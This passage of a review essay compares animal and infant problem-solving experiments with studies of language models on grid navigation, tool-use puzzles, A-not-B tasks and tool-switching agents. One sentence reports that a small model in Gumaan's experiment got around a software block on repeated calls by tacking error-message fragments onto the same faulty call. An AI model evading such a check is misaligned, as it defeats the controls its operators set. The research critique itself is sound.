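The seventh model, Qwen2.5-72B, failed almost everywhere. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every problem when a direct route was open, but very few that required a long detour. Kimi K2.5's performance dropped less as detours grew longer, perhaps because it spent much more time on each problem. On the largest grids it took about five minutes per response, compared with 25 seconds for Claude Opus. Malek and colleagues left every model's reasoning at its default setting and note that more reasoning might extend the models' abilities.

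These figures do not show that detours themselves cause the failures, because a layout with a longer detour usually needs a longer plan, and plan length alone also predicts failure. Claude Opus succeeded on 99.7% of attempts when the reference plan had at most 10 actions and on 22% when it had more than 30. Malek and colleagues warn that detour length and plan length are correlated by construction, and that separating them would require comparing layouts with equally long plans but different detours. One layout could require a 20-action walk across an open room, and the other a 20-action route around a wall to a ball a few cells away. If models did much worse on the second layout, that would show that the detour itself causes failures.

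The models' written reasoning is some evidence that detours matter. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet usually proposed an L-shaped route, then checked the list of objects for anything on it. If something was in the way, they shifted the route by a row or column and checked again. This works well when a nearly direct route exists, which was true of 79% of layouts in the smallest rooms but only 32% in the largest.

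When no simple route was clear, the models kept no record of the routes they had already ruled out. In one failed response, Claude Opus found an obstacle in row 14, tried rows 13 and 15, went back to row 14, and chose a route it had only partly checked. Malek and colleagues predict that giving the model a record of rejected routes would help and that telling it to check more carefully would not, but they have not tested this. Their description of the method is based mainly on one response they read in full, and a model helped them check others.

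A frog at a wide fence and Claude Opus in a crowded room both start with a nearly direct path to the goal. But the frog appears to fail because it is too strongly attracted to the worm, whereas Claude Opus looked for obstacles more often when it failed. On the largest grids, its failed responses used the word "block" 7.9 times on average, compared with 2.5 times in its successful ones. Word counts are a crude measure, but these do not suggest that Claude Opus rushed at the goal and ignored obstacles.

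### Moving into a barrier again and again

Some of the models' plans look much more like the frog's behavior. In one 32 × 32 room, Kimi K2.5 had to reach a red ball at column 1, row 18. Its plan took the agent to column 10, row 17, and then moved it forward into a grey ball nine times in a row. The agent finished eight cells from its goal.

The model wrote all 23 actions before the first one was carried out, so it had no evidence that the repeated move was failing. The repetition therefore wasn't perseveration, which means repeating a response after evidence that it has stopped working. The model planned the nine moves as one straight run along a row that it wrongly took to be clear. Nine steps from column 10 would have brought the agent to column 1, directly above the red ball, and the next action was a turn to face it. The prompt had listed the grey ball's position, so the model either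 overlooked the grey ball or lost track of where it was.

Other failures look like the text loops that language models sometimes fall into. On the largest grids, Qwen2.5-72B's failed plans averaged 1,902 actions, including 482 attempts to enter an occupied cell. Twice on smaller grids, it kept writing actions until it ran out of space at 4,092, and happened to reach the ball along the way. Plans this long have little to do with where the goal is.

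Poor spatial tracking could also lead a model to plan a path into an obstacle. Malek and colleagues tested spatial tracking separately by giving the models a sequence of actions and asking where the agent would end up. For sequences of 26 actions or more, Kimi K2.5 was right 93% of the time and Claude Opus 77%, so trouble following the agent's movements probably isn't the main reason these two fail. It may well be the main reason for Llama 4 Scout, which was right only 5% of the time. The test is weaker evidence of whether a model keeps track of obstacles, because when a sequence never meets one, the model can answer correctly without knowing where the obstacles are.

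An experimenter must tell a model that a move has failed and see what it does next to find out whether it fails to hold back. In *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave agents feedback in household tasks, science experiments and a grid world. They counted a "retry loop" whenever an agent repeated the same action at least three times in a row. They compared ordinary language models, which write one word or word fragment at a time, with diffusion language models, which produce many at once. The diffusion models got into retry loops far more often and completed between 2% and 7.5% of tasks on average, against 32% and 45% for the two ordinary models.

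Lu and colleagues think that the diffusion models rely too heavily on the most recent text. If so, the repetition is more like a text loop than the frog's pushing, although a record of failed attempts can itself prompt a model to repeat them. The comparison covers only small models of seven or eight billion parameters. The count is based only on repetition, so it could include three useful steps down a corridor as well as three bumps into a wall.

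A closer counterpart to the frog experiment would have a model move one step at a time toward a goal behind a barrier. The task description wouldn't mention the barrier, since doing so could suggest going around it. After each failed move, the software would report that the agent had not moved. A model that tried the same move a few times and then went sideways would be using the feedback. To test for something like the pull of visible food, the experimenter could state the goal's position after every move in one condition and only at the start in another. The route and the barrier would be the same in both, so poor spatial tracking would be an unlikely explanation if the model tried to move through the barrier more often when the goal's position was repeated. A third condition could repeat an equally long but irrelevant sentence after every move, to check whether the extra text alone caused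 the repeated attempts.

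## Means-end and tool-use puzzles

In a means-end task, the subject must do something that is useful only because it puts the goal within reach. For example, an infant who wants a toy at the far end of a cloth must pull the cloth, which is of little interest in itself. Unlike a detour, this may not require moving away from the goal, but the subject must act on a different object first.

### Pulling a cloth to reach a toy

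Infants learn to use one object to get another in the second half of their first year. According to *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, six-month-olds who see a bright ball on a stiff handle point toward the ball and ignore the handle, whereas most infants of eight or ten months grasp the handle while looking at the ball. They take a few weeks longer to learn to pull a string or cloth, which looks like a separate object from the toy. At nine or ten months they can get a toy that sits on a cloth or hangs on a string, but they succeed less often with a stick or hook that lies near the toy.

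The psychologist Peter Willatts reported that eight-month-olds pull a cloth intentionally to get a toy. *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool* offers a simpler explanation. Infants may automatically pull any cloth in front of them, and go for the toy only after its movement catches their eye and it comes within reach. The same work found that infants did not really understand how to use a rake until about 18 months. Younger infants succeeded when there was no gap between rake and toy, but then almost any pull would have brought the toy closer.

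Some researchers try to exclude accidental pulls by checking where the infant looks. In *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Anticipatorily Plan Their Actions According to Expected Object Weight*, a pull counted only if the infant looked at the block on the cloth both before reaching for the cloth and while pulling it. This helps, but an infant could still meet the criterion by staring at an interesting block while automatically pulling the cloth.

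A better control offers several strings, only one of which is tied to the toy. An infant who pulls any available string will usually pick the wrong one. Infants start pulling single strings and cloths at about seven to nine months, but *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* reports that young infants find it very difficult to choose the right string from several. Even a correct choice may only reflect practice. Dogs can learn to pick the right support by its appearance, as Müller, Riemer and colleagues found in *Dogs learn to solve the support problem based on perceptual cues* (2014).

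### The trap tube

Using a separate tool is harder, and even the children did badly at the Animal-AI level that required it. The best-known tool-use puzzle for animals is the trap tube, a clear horizontal tube with food inside and a hole in its floor that leads to a small trap. The animal has to push the food out with a stick, and if it inserts the stick at the wrong end, the food falls into the trap.

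Visalberghi and Limongelli (*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, 1994) gave this puzzle to four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. Each monkey had 140 trials. Three did no better than chance, but the fourth, Rb, succeeded on 95% of its last 60 trials. Further tests showed that Rb was relying on distance.

A simple distance rule is to insert the stick at whichever end is farther from the food. Suppose the tube is 40 cm long, the trap is in the middle, and the food lies 5 cm to the right of the trap. The left end is farther away, so the animal pushes from the left and the food comes out on the right. With the trap in the middle, the rule works wherever the food is. But if the experimenter moves the trap to 10 cm from the left end and puts the food 5 cm to its right, the right end is now farther from the food,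 so an animal following the rule pushes the food left into the trap.

Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) reported in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* that two of five chimpanzees learned to solve a puzzle that involved using a stick to get food. A second experiment ruled out the explanation that these two were following a rule based on distance. The researchers thought it more likely that they understood what the stick would do to the food.

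### Turning the tube upside down

Visalberghi and Limongelli also used a control condition in which they turned the tube over. The trap was then above the food, so the food could not fall in and the animal could use either end of the tube. An animal that had avoided the trap because it expected to lose the food should no longer care which end it used, whereas one that had learned a rule about the trap's position should keep following that rule.

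The results have been mixed. *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes* (Martin-Ordas and Call, 2009) cites studies in which capuchins and chimpanzees kept avoiding the harmless trap, which suggests that they had learned a cue. In other studies the animals stopped avoiding it. In one of these, Mulcahy and Call (2006) let apes rake the food toward themselves as well as push it away.

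Either result is hard to interpret. An animal may understand the trap and still avoid it when it is harmless, because it loses nothing by sticking with a method that works. If the animal stops avoiding the trap, it may be treating the upside-down tube as a new puzzle, since turning the tube over changes how the trap looks as well as what it does.

Martin-Ordas and Call tried to solve the second problem by removing only the hole. They tested eight apes that had already solved a trap tube. The fake trap hung below like the real one but had no opening into the tube. Before the test, the apes could drag food out with their fingers and find that the floor was solid. The researchers concluded that four of the eight apes were responding to the hole itself. The other problem remains because an ape also loses nothing by avoiding a fake trap.

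Martin-Ordas and Call also describe how much performance can depend on who positions the tool. In a table version of the puzzle, the animal can pull food toward itself over a solid surface or over a hole. When experimenters placed a rake behind each piece of food, fewer than 10% of chimpanzees learned to choose correctly within 20 trials. When the animals could place the rake themselves, 74% succeeded within 10 trials, so an experimenter who used only pre-placed rakes would have greatly underestimated their ability.

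In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) used a different control. Their crows learned to drop stones into a tube of water to raise floating food within reach, and to choose objects that worked. In the control task, the link between the correct object and the food was arbitrary, and the crows did not learn which object to choose. If they had simply been learning which objects led to food, they should have learned both versions.

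### A trap tube for trained agents

*Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders et al., 2019) rebuilt the trap tube as a 12 × 12 grid for reinforcement-learning agents. The agent had to grasp a tool and use it to get the food out through an exit, and was rewarded only if it reached the food within 50 steps. A standard learning agent failed in all five training runs. An agent with an added internal "curiosity" reward to encourage exploration succeeded in all five, after an average of about 102,000 attempts.

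Wenke and colleagues then varied the layout, the colors, and which object looked like the tool. The successful agent failed every variation. A new agent trained on puzzles that combined all three changes solved 24% of such puzzles, but only 2% of those with just a new layout and none with just new colors. It had apparently not learned to handle each change separately. None of the variations made the trap harmless, so the experiment tested generalization but did not repeat the inverted-tube control.

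### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues come closer to that control in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. At each step the model receives a text map of a square grid showing the walls, the goal and the agent's position, and replies with a move up, down, left or right.

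The researchers showed the model the whole grid because it did badly when they hid the parts it hadn't seen. In that version, it retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls. Both models reasoned mostly about their current position and very little about their earlier moves. With the whole grid in view, the task requires no exploration or memory, so the model's errors are easier to interpret.

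Arghal and colleagues compared each move with the best moves available, which they found with a standard search algorithm:

accuracy = number of moves that begin a shortest route to the goal ÷ total number of moves

If the goal is up and to the right in an empty room, for example, both "up" and "right" are correct. The researchers generated 300 grids, ranging in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and in layout from open rooms to mazes, and ran the agent ten times on each. Accuracy fell as the grids got larger and the walls denser. In one analysis, it dropped from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 67% in the most maze-like grids. An agent that pursues the goal with limited ability would show this pattern, but so would one that just heads toward the goal and gets stuck more often when there are more walls.

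The researchers also altered the grids without changing their difficulty. They mirrored a grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant differences in performance, and they concluded that the model was responding to relevant features of the task.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. A model that tended to move right would do better on some grids than on their mirror images and worse on others, and over many random grids these differences would roughly cancel. A more sensitive test would compare the score difference between a grid and its mirror image with the difference between two sets of runs on the same grid.

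### A key with nothing to unlock

For the means-end tests, Arghal and colleagues added keys and doors. The agent picks up a key by moving onto its cell, and a locked door opens when the agent stands next to it with the key. In the first condition, a door blocks the way to the goal. The second has a key but no door. The last two conditions use a grid with two equally short paths. The third places a useless key on one of them, and the fourth has no key. The researchers ran the agent 100 times in each condition.

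| | Key and door | Key, no door | Two paths, key on one | Two paths, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy of moves | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

The model always got through the door, but the prompt had explained that keys unlock doors and that, if a door is in the way, the agent must fetch the key first. The result shows that the model can follow this instruction in a simple grid, but not that it could discover the connection for itself.

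When the grid had no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, even though the prompt asked it to use as few steps as possible. Arghal and colleagues also report that 75% of its incorrect moves went toward the key. This is weaker evidence than the pickup rate, because a step in this type of grid usually takes the agent either one cell closer to the key or one cell farther away, so about half of random errors might go toward it. Errors were also only about 3% of moves. The pickup rate has a limitation too, since the agent may sometimes have been able to collect the key without leaving a shortest route.

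On the grid with two paths, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. This suggests that the key attracted it, but the agent might have favored that side of the grid anyway. Checking this requires knowing how often it took the same path when the key was absent. Arghal and colleagues instead report how much the routes with and without the key overlapped, which was about 66% on average. Since the model's choices vary from run to run, the routes would have differed somewhat even without any key. The drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% could easily be chance.

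Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys matter, for instance because collecting a key usually leads to progress in games. The prompt could also be responsible. It described keys and doors at length, stressed that the key had to come first, and told the model at every step whether it was carrying a key.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing the word and the instructions independently. One version would call the object a key but omit the instructions about doors. Another would keep the instructions but replace "key" with a made-up word. If the object attracted the model only when it was called a key, the association from training would be the better explanation. If it attracted the model only when the prompt explained how to open doors, the instructions would be the better explanation.

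### The useless key and the harmless trap

With both the useless key and the inverted trap, the experimenter removes the reason for an action and checks whether the subject still performs it. The tests therefore concern what Heyes and Dickinson called belief, and provide little evidence about whether the subject wants the reward.

The useless key is in one respect a better test than the harmless trap. An ape loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, but an agent that leaves the shortest route to fetch a useless key does worse at its task. This advantage disappears on the grid with two equally short paths, where collecting the key takes no extra steps.

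The comparison has other weaknesses. Rb, the capuchin that solved the trap tube, had many trials to learn a rule, which the experimenters then tested on nearly the same apparatus. GPT-OSS-20B had no comparable training on these grids, so any tendency to collect keys must come from its earlier training or the prompt. The model also ignored the key in 83% of runs without a door, which suggests that it usually took the missing door into account. If a monkey avoided the inverted trap in only 17% of trials, that would not be good evidence that it was following a fixed rule.

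### Looking inside the model

An agent that turns into a dead end may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it with a mistaken idea of where the walls are. Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by examining the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. They trained probes, small programs that predict a fact about the task from the activations. If a probe predicts accurately on new grids, the activations must contain information about that fact.

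One probe predicted what was in each cell of the grid. It was right about 70% of the time, and it usually labeled the correct cells as the agent and the goal, but it also gave those labels to neighboring cells. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two cells off on average, even on the largest grids. The probe was much worse at finding walls. Its overall accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterward.

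Arghal and colleagues treated the probe's map as an estimate of what the model believed and checked the model's moves against it. On the 15 × 15 grids, about 21 of every 100 moves were wrong on the true map, but about 13 of those 21 would have been correct on the probe's map. Across all grid sizes, the probe's map accounted for an average of 58% of the wrong moves. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

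That is possible, but the model might also know about a wall and still head straight for the goal, like the frog that pushes at a wide fence. If the probe's map is missing that wall, the move would count as reasonable. The probe's map also seems to be less accurate than the information the model was using. Moves that were wrong on the probe's map were usually right on the true one, in 87% of cases on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest.

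A second type of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves together. Before the model reasoned, the best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and about 0.1% for random guessing. After reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time, but this is less surprising because the model has usually chosen its move by then. The results from before reasoning suggest that the activations contain a rough plan. But routes often continue in the same direction for several steps, so a probe that detected only the general direction of the goal would also do better than random guessing.

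Probes reveal what information is present in a model, but the model may not use it to choose a move. To test this, Arghal and colleagues ran the model on pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, including attempts at the places where the probes had found their information. The move changed when they copied all the layers, either at the text of the map or just before the model's answer. Copying every layer at the text of the map is close to giving the model the other map, so it doesn't show that the model chooses its moves using the information the probes found.

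## A-not-B errors and rule switching

An infant who has learned how to get a toy also has to change her method when it stops working. In the 1930s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described a failure to do this. An adult hides a toy under cover A several times, and each time the infant finds it. The adult then hides the toy under cover B while the infant watches, but the infant still reaches for A. This A-not-B error is typical of infants between about 8 and 12 months old.

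Piaget thought that infants of this age do not yet understand that the toy exists independently of their actions, and instead see it as something that appears when they reach for A. But infants sometimes make the error even when the covers are transparent and they can see the toy at B, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Three explanations of the error

The psychologist Adele Diamond attributes the error to weak inhibitory control and a short memory. Reaching for A has worked several times, and the infant cannot yet hold back that response while remembering where the toy went. Infants usually reach correctly if they can search immediately. In Diamond's 1985 study, the delay needed to produce the error grew by about two seconds for each month of age, from under two seconds at seven and a half months to over ten seconds at twelve months. Some infants looked at B while reaching for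 A, which suggests that they had some idea where the toy was.

Linda Smith and Esther Thelen proposed that each reach leaves a trace that makes the next reach in the same direction more likely. The infant's choice depends on how this trace combines with the effect of what she has just seen. Their explanation does not assume that she knows the right answer and fails to act on it. They and their colleagues produced the error without hiding anything, by drawing the infant's attention to one of two lids. Infants made fewer errors if the experimenter stood them up between the A trials and the B trials. This change of posture could weaken the link with an infant's earlier reaches, but it should not affect what she believes about a toy.

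József Topál and colleagues proposed in 2008 that infants make the error because they mistake the hiding game for a lesson. In the usual version of the task, the adult makes eye contact and talks to the infant while hiding the toy, so the infant may conclude that she is being taught where this type of toy belongs. Ten-month-olds made the error less often when the adult hid the toy without communicating with them. Researchers who favor Smith and Thelen's account replied that eye contact and speech also direct an infant's attention, and so could strengthen the infant's tendency to reach for A without teaching her anything.

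### The language version of 2024

*In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) adapted the task for language models by replacing the two hiding places with two answers to a multiple-choice question. The model read several example questions with their answers, then answered a new question with a single letter. In the ordinary condition, the correct answers to the examples were a mix of A and B. In the A-not-B condition, they were all A, and the correct answer to the new question was B.

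The researchers tested four downloadable models with 3, 5, 10 or 25 examples. They took the questions from four datasets covering arithmetic (MathQA), common sense (CommonsenseQA), what a word in a sentence refers to (Winogrande) and science (SciQ). The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 25 examples, first in the ordinary condition and then in the A-not-B condition.

| Model | MathQA | CommonsenseQA | Winogrande | SciQ |
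|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 36% → 6% | 92% → 62% | 50% → 28% | 96% → 90% |
| Llama3-70b | 28% → 24% | 92% → 90% | 86% → 78% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen1.5-7b | 86% → 92% | 98% → 96% | 98% → 96% | 96% → 94% |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 50% → 28% | 94% → 92% | 82% → 82% | 92% → 94% |

The headline result is an 83.3% drop for Llama3-8b on MathQA. This is a relative figure:

(36 − 6) ÷ 36 = 83.3%

The score fell by 30 percentage points. It fell by the same amount on CommonsenseQA, but the relative drop there was only 33% because the model started at 92%.

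Han and colleagues conclude that these models have about as much inhibitory control as human infants. Their argument requires that the model can answer the question when the examples don't mislead it, just as an infant can find a toy at B if nobody has hidden it at A first. The MathQA result does not meet this condition. Guessing between two options would give a score of about 50%, but in the ordinary condition Llama3-8b scored 36% and Llama3-70b scored 28%. Scores this far below chance suggest that something other than arithmetic was affecting the answers, such as a preference for one letter or replies in the wrong format. The CommonsenseQA result is better evidence, because Llama3-8b could answer most of those questions.

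The effect is also much less consistent than the headline result suggests. Across 64 comparisons (four models, four datasets and four numbers of examples), the score fell in 29, rose in 29 and stayed the same in six. With three examples, it rose in 11 of 16 comparisons. With 25 examples, it fell in 12 of 16, though often by only two points. Llama3-8b accounts for 12 of the 29 falls.

Qwen1.5-7b did better on MathQA in the A-not-B condition at every number of examples. With three examples, it scored 88%, compared with 64% in the ordinary condition. Han and colleagues attribute this to a preference for one letter over the other. When they relabeled the options C and D, or E and F, the scores fell as they had expected, by 7% to 41% in relative terms. The relabeling supports their explanation, but it also shows that the choice of letters can reverse the result. They describe moving the correct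 answer to B only for the A-not-B condition, which may be part of the problem. If the correct answer was sometimes A in the ordinary condition, a model that preferred B would have scored higher in the A-not-B condition for that reason alone.

One of their follow-up experiments avoids this problem. It used five options and 80 examples, and the answer to the final question was E in both conditions. In the ordinary condition, each letter was the correct answer to 16 examples, while in the other, A, B, C and D were each correct 20 times and E never was. Both Llama3 models still did worse when E was never the correct answer in the examples, so the pattern of earlier answers did affect them.

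### Is choosing A a failure of inhibition?

A run of A answers gives some reason to expect another A. Suppose a reader starts with no idea how often the answer will be A and considers every proportion equally likely. After n answers in a row have all been A, a standard result known as Laplace's rule of succession gives

chance that the next answer is A = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Suppose that the reader's own attempt at the question favors B by 9 to 1. After three examples, the pattern favors A by 4 to 1 (80%), so B is still the better choice, by 9 to 4. After 25 examples, the pattern favors A by 26 to 1 (96%), so A becomes the better choice, by 26 to 9. Even a reader with no trouble inhibiting a response would switch from B to A as the number of examples grew.

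This explanation fits the main trends. Errors increased with the number of examples and were most common in arithmetic, where the models' confidence was lowest. Larger models, which could presumably answer more questions correctly, lost less accuracy on average. Weak inhibition would also explain the increase with more examples and might explain the other trends, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

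In the infant's task, by contrast, the pattern of earlier hiding places is irrelevant because the infant has just seen the toy go under B. Topál's explanation of the infant error is therefore the closest of the three to the model's case. People put examples in a prompt to show the model how to respond, so a model that continues the pattern may be learning the wrong lesson from a demonstration.

A more faithful language version would remove the uncertainty. The experimenter could state several times that a toy is in box A, then state that someone has moved it to box B, and ask where it is. The correct answer would be B however many times the first statement was repeated. If a model answered A more often as the repetitions increased, its error would look much more like the infant's. The experimenter would also need a version with the letters reversed, to rule out a preference for A.

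Han and colleagues also asked Llama3-8b to explain its reasoning on MathQA. It scored 48% with no examples and 18% with 25 misleading ones, which is still a large fall, though without explanations it scored only 6% with the misleading examples. They also tested four mathematics students, whose scores were almost the same in both conditions. Besides being a very small group, the students solved the example questions themselves, whereas the models were given the answers.

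In all these experiments, the model gives one answer and receives no feedback, so its error isn't perseveration. Testing for perseveration requires feedback after each choice.

### Reversals and card sorting

In a reversal learning task, the subject learns which of two options brings a reward, and then the experimenter switches the reward to the other option without warning. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave this task to 16 language models. On each of 40 turns, the model chose the left or right arm of an imaginary slot machine. One arm paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds were swapped halfway through.

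Most of the models adapted, usually staying with an arm that had just given a reward and switching away from one that hadn't. But in five of the 44 combinations of model and prompting style, including both versions of o1-mini, the model kept its original preference after the swap. These five scored between 45 and 50, while random choices averaged 56. An agent that scores worse than chance here must be following some pattern, and one obvious possibility is that it keeps choosing the old arm.

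The scores measure how closely the frequency of a model's choices matched the frequency of the rewards. The better arm gave a reward only 80% of the time, so if an agent always chose it, the scoring would count the 20-point difference as an error. A lower score can therefore mean either that an agent failed to notice the swap or that it was good at collecting rewards.

In a second task, one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, and they swapped every two turns. No model learned to anticipate the swaps. Staying after a win and switching after a loss works poorly here. An agent that follows this rule and wins twice on the left tries left again and loses, switches to the right and wins, then tries right again just as the reward moves back. After the first two turns, it wins exactly half the time. It responds correctly to each loss but misses the larger pattern, so its errors are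 not perseveration either.

Li and colleagues also used a text version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard test of set shifting, the ability to switch from one rule to another. The model had to match a card such as "triangle green 4" with one of four others by shape, color or number. The only feedback was whether each choice was right, and the rule changed every 12 turns. Average accuracy across the models was as follows:

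| Turns | 1–12 | 13–24 | 25–36 | 37–48 | 49–60 | 61–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Shape | Color | Number | Shape | Color | Number |
| Accuracy | 80% | 44% | 26% | 76% | 47% | 45% |

The models tended to go back to sorting by shape after the rule had changed, which looks like perseveration. But they might have favored shape because it was the first word in every card's description. Since the first rule was always shape, both explanations predict the same errors. Starting some runs with color or number would distinguish the two explanations. If the models then kept returning to the first rule, perseveration would be the better explanation.

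### When an agent's tools stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested set shifting in a more realistic task, in which an agent helped a user arrange meetings over 90 turns. To find a free time, the agent had three groups of interchangeable tools, here called A, B and C, but only one group worked at any moment. The other tools returned only a failure notice. Group A worked for the first 15 turns, then the working group changed to B without warning.

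After turn 40, Ye continued each run in three ways from the same saved state. In the first version group B kept working, in the second group A started working again, and in the third the agent had to find group C, which had never worked before. The first version is the control and shows how often the agent would have gone wrong without a change. The table gives the percentage of the next 25 turns in which the agent called no working tool, averaged over 16 runs.

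| Model | No change (B) | Back to A | New group (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 17% | 57% |

All four models did worst when they had to find C, a group that had never worked before. An agent can miss C without being stuck on B, so Ye picked out the runs in which at least 80% of the agent's calls had gone to B just before the change. DeepSeek did so in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. In those runs, DeepSeek missed C on 36% of turns and Gemini on 71%, and on nearly all of the missed turns they went back to B. This is good evidence of perseveration. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so most of its failures had some other cause.

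GPT-5.5 had also settled on B in only two runs. It often called tools from several groups in the same turn, which usually included one that worked. This shows up as a poor result on Ye's main score, which multiplies together the share of calls that went to the working group after each change. For example, an agent that calls one tool from every group on every turn will always find one that works. But only a third of its calls go to the right group, so after two changes it scores

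1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or about 0.11

GPT-5.5's average was 0.14, even though it completed nearly all its tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly when it had to find C. It missed C on 1% of turns, but Ye ran that test only six times.

The agents may also have had little reason to look for a working tool. In one run that Ye describes, DeepSeek had used only group A from the start. At turn 41 it tried two tools from that group, and both failed. It then took a meeting time from a separate tool for comparing time zones, drafted the email and stopped. It did much the same for the remaining 24 turns. Ye's scoring counts these turns as failures, but nothing in the feedback the agent received showed that the email was inadequate. Like an ape that avoids a harmless trap, the agent may have kept to its routine because doing so had no apparent drawback.

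Ye then told the models to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. DeepSeek's average score rose from 0.38 to 0.74 and GPT-5.5's from 0.14 to 0.86, and both stopped missing group C. DeepSeek could evidently abandon a failed tool when told to, so its earlier persistence was not a fixed inability to hold back a response. The other two models barely improved. A clearer failure notice, stating that the tool was temporarily unavailable, did not help DeepSeek or GPT-5.5 switch, but Ye tried this in only a few runs.

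### Why a failed call can make a repeat more likely

An agent's software normally adds each failed call and its error message to the transcript that the model reads before its next step. The purpose is to help the model avoid the same mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that in small models it does the opposite. He measured how the record of a failure changes the probability that the model will write the same call again:

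corrective gain = log P(failed call, before the failure is recorded) − log P(failed call, after it is recorded)

The gain is positive when the record discourages a repeat and negative when it encourages one. Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The average gain was negative for every model, at about −1.03 for each token (a word or part of a word) in the call. A gain of that size multiplies each token's probability by about 2.8. Over a ten-token call, the probability rises by a factor of about 30,000, enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance into 3%.

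Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it. When the models always chose the likeliest next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The rate after the failure ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two others.

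To find the cause, he replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. The models still became much more likely to repeat the failed call. The call's presence in the transcript accounted for about 83% of the effect, and the error message accounted for the rest. Adding detail to the message made no clear difference, but quoting the failed call in it a second time made a repeat slightly more likely. The models seem to have been copying text from the transcript, and being told that the call had failed was not enough to prevent this.

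Gumaan then ran one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 office tasks with up to six steps each, and varied what happened to failed calls.

| After a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one exactly | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and error message stay in the transcript | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A description of the error replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
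| The software deletes the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| The software prevents the model from writing the call again | 8% | 42% |
| A description replaces the call, and the software prevents a repeat | 7% | 33% |

Deleting the failed step made matters much worse, because the model always chose the most likely next token and so wrote the same call whenever it read the same transcript. A model with some randomness in its choices would sometimes have written a different call. Blocking the repeated call reduced repetition, but the model solved no additional tasks. In one run, it got around the block by adding pieces of the error message to the same faulty call. Telling the model not to repeat calls seems to have helped it solve more tasks, but the fall in repetition could easily be due to chance.

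This copying may explain other repeated failures, including the retry loops that Lu and colleagues counted in small models. The copying fits the definition of perseveration but is very different from a rat's habit. The habit takes hundreds of rewarded presses to form, but these models became more likely to repeat a call that had failed on its only attempt. Their repetition also differs from the infant's error in Piaget's task, where reaching for A had worked before. The closest parallel is Smith and Thelen's account, in which an earlier reach makes the next one more likely whether or not there was a toy to find. That parallel is loose because a transcript keeps every word, unlike an infant's memory of a reach, which fades.

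Nobody yet knows whether copying explains the behavior of larger models. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family that Gumaan tested, and he warns against extrapolating the trend to untested sizes. Ye's results also suggest that larger models behave differently, since a simple instruction was enough to make DeepSeek abandon a failed tool. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights are public, so a researcher could test whether copying is the cause. They could take a run in which the model had settled on group B and replace each failed call to B with a plain description of the failure. If the model then switched to group C much sooner, copying would be a likely cause of its persistence. If it kept calling B, the cause would more likely be B's long record of earlier successes or the lack of any reason to look further.

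## Rodent experiments rewritten as text: CheeseBench

In most of the tests so far, the prompt stated the goal, such as reaching a red ball or arranging a meeting. A laboratory rat gets no instructions and has to learn the goal from its rewards. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) put language models in a similar position by turning nine classic rodent experiments into text. The first version, from April 2026, tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download. A revision in May added frontier models, the most capable models from the large AI companies.

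### Nine tasks and one prompt

Each apparatus is a grid of characters. In the top-down view, # marks a wall and an arrow shows the agent's position and direction. The agent has four commands: move forward, turn left, turn right and stay. In each reply, the model issues up to eight commands and writes itself a note of up to 500 characters. Software carries out the commands and returns the new grid and a numerical reward. By default, the model also sees its last five exchanges with the software.

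| Task | What the agent has to do | Trials | Steps per trial | Rodent reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
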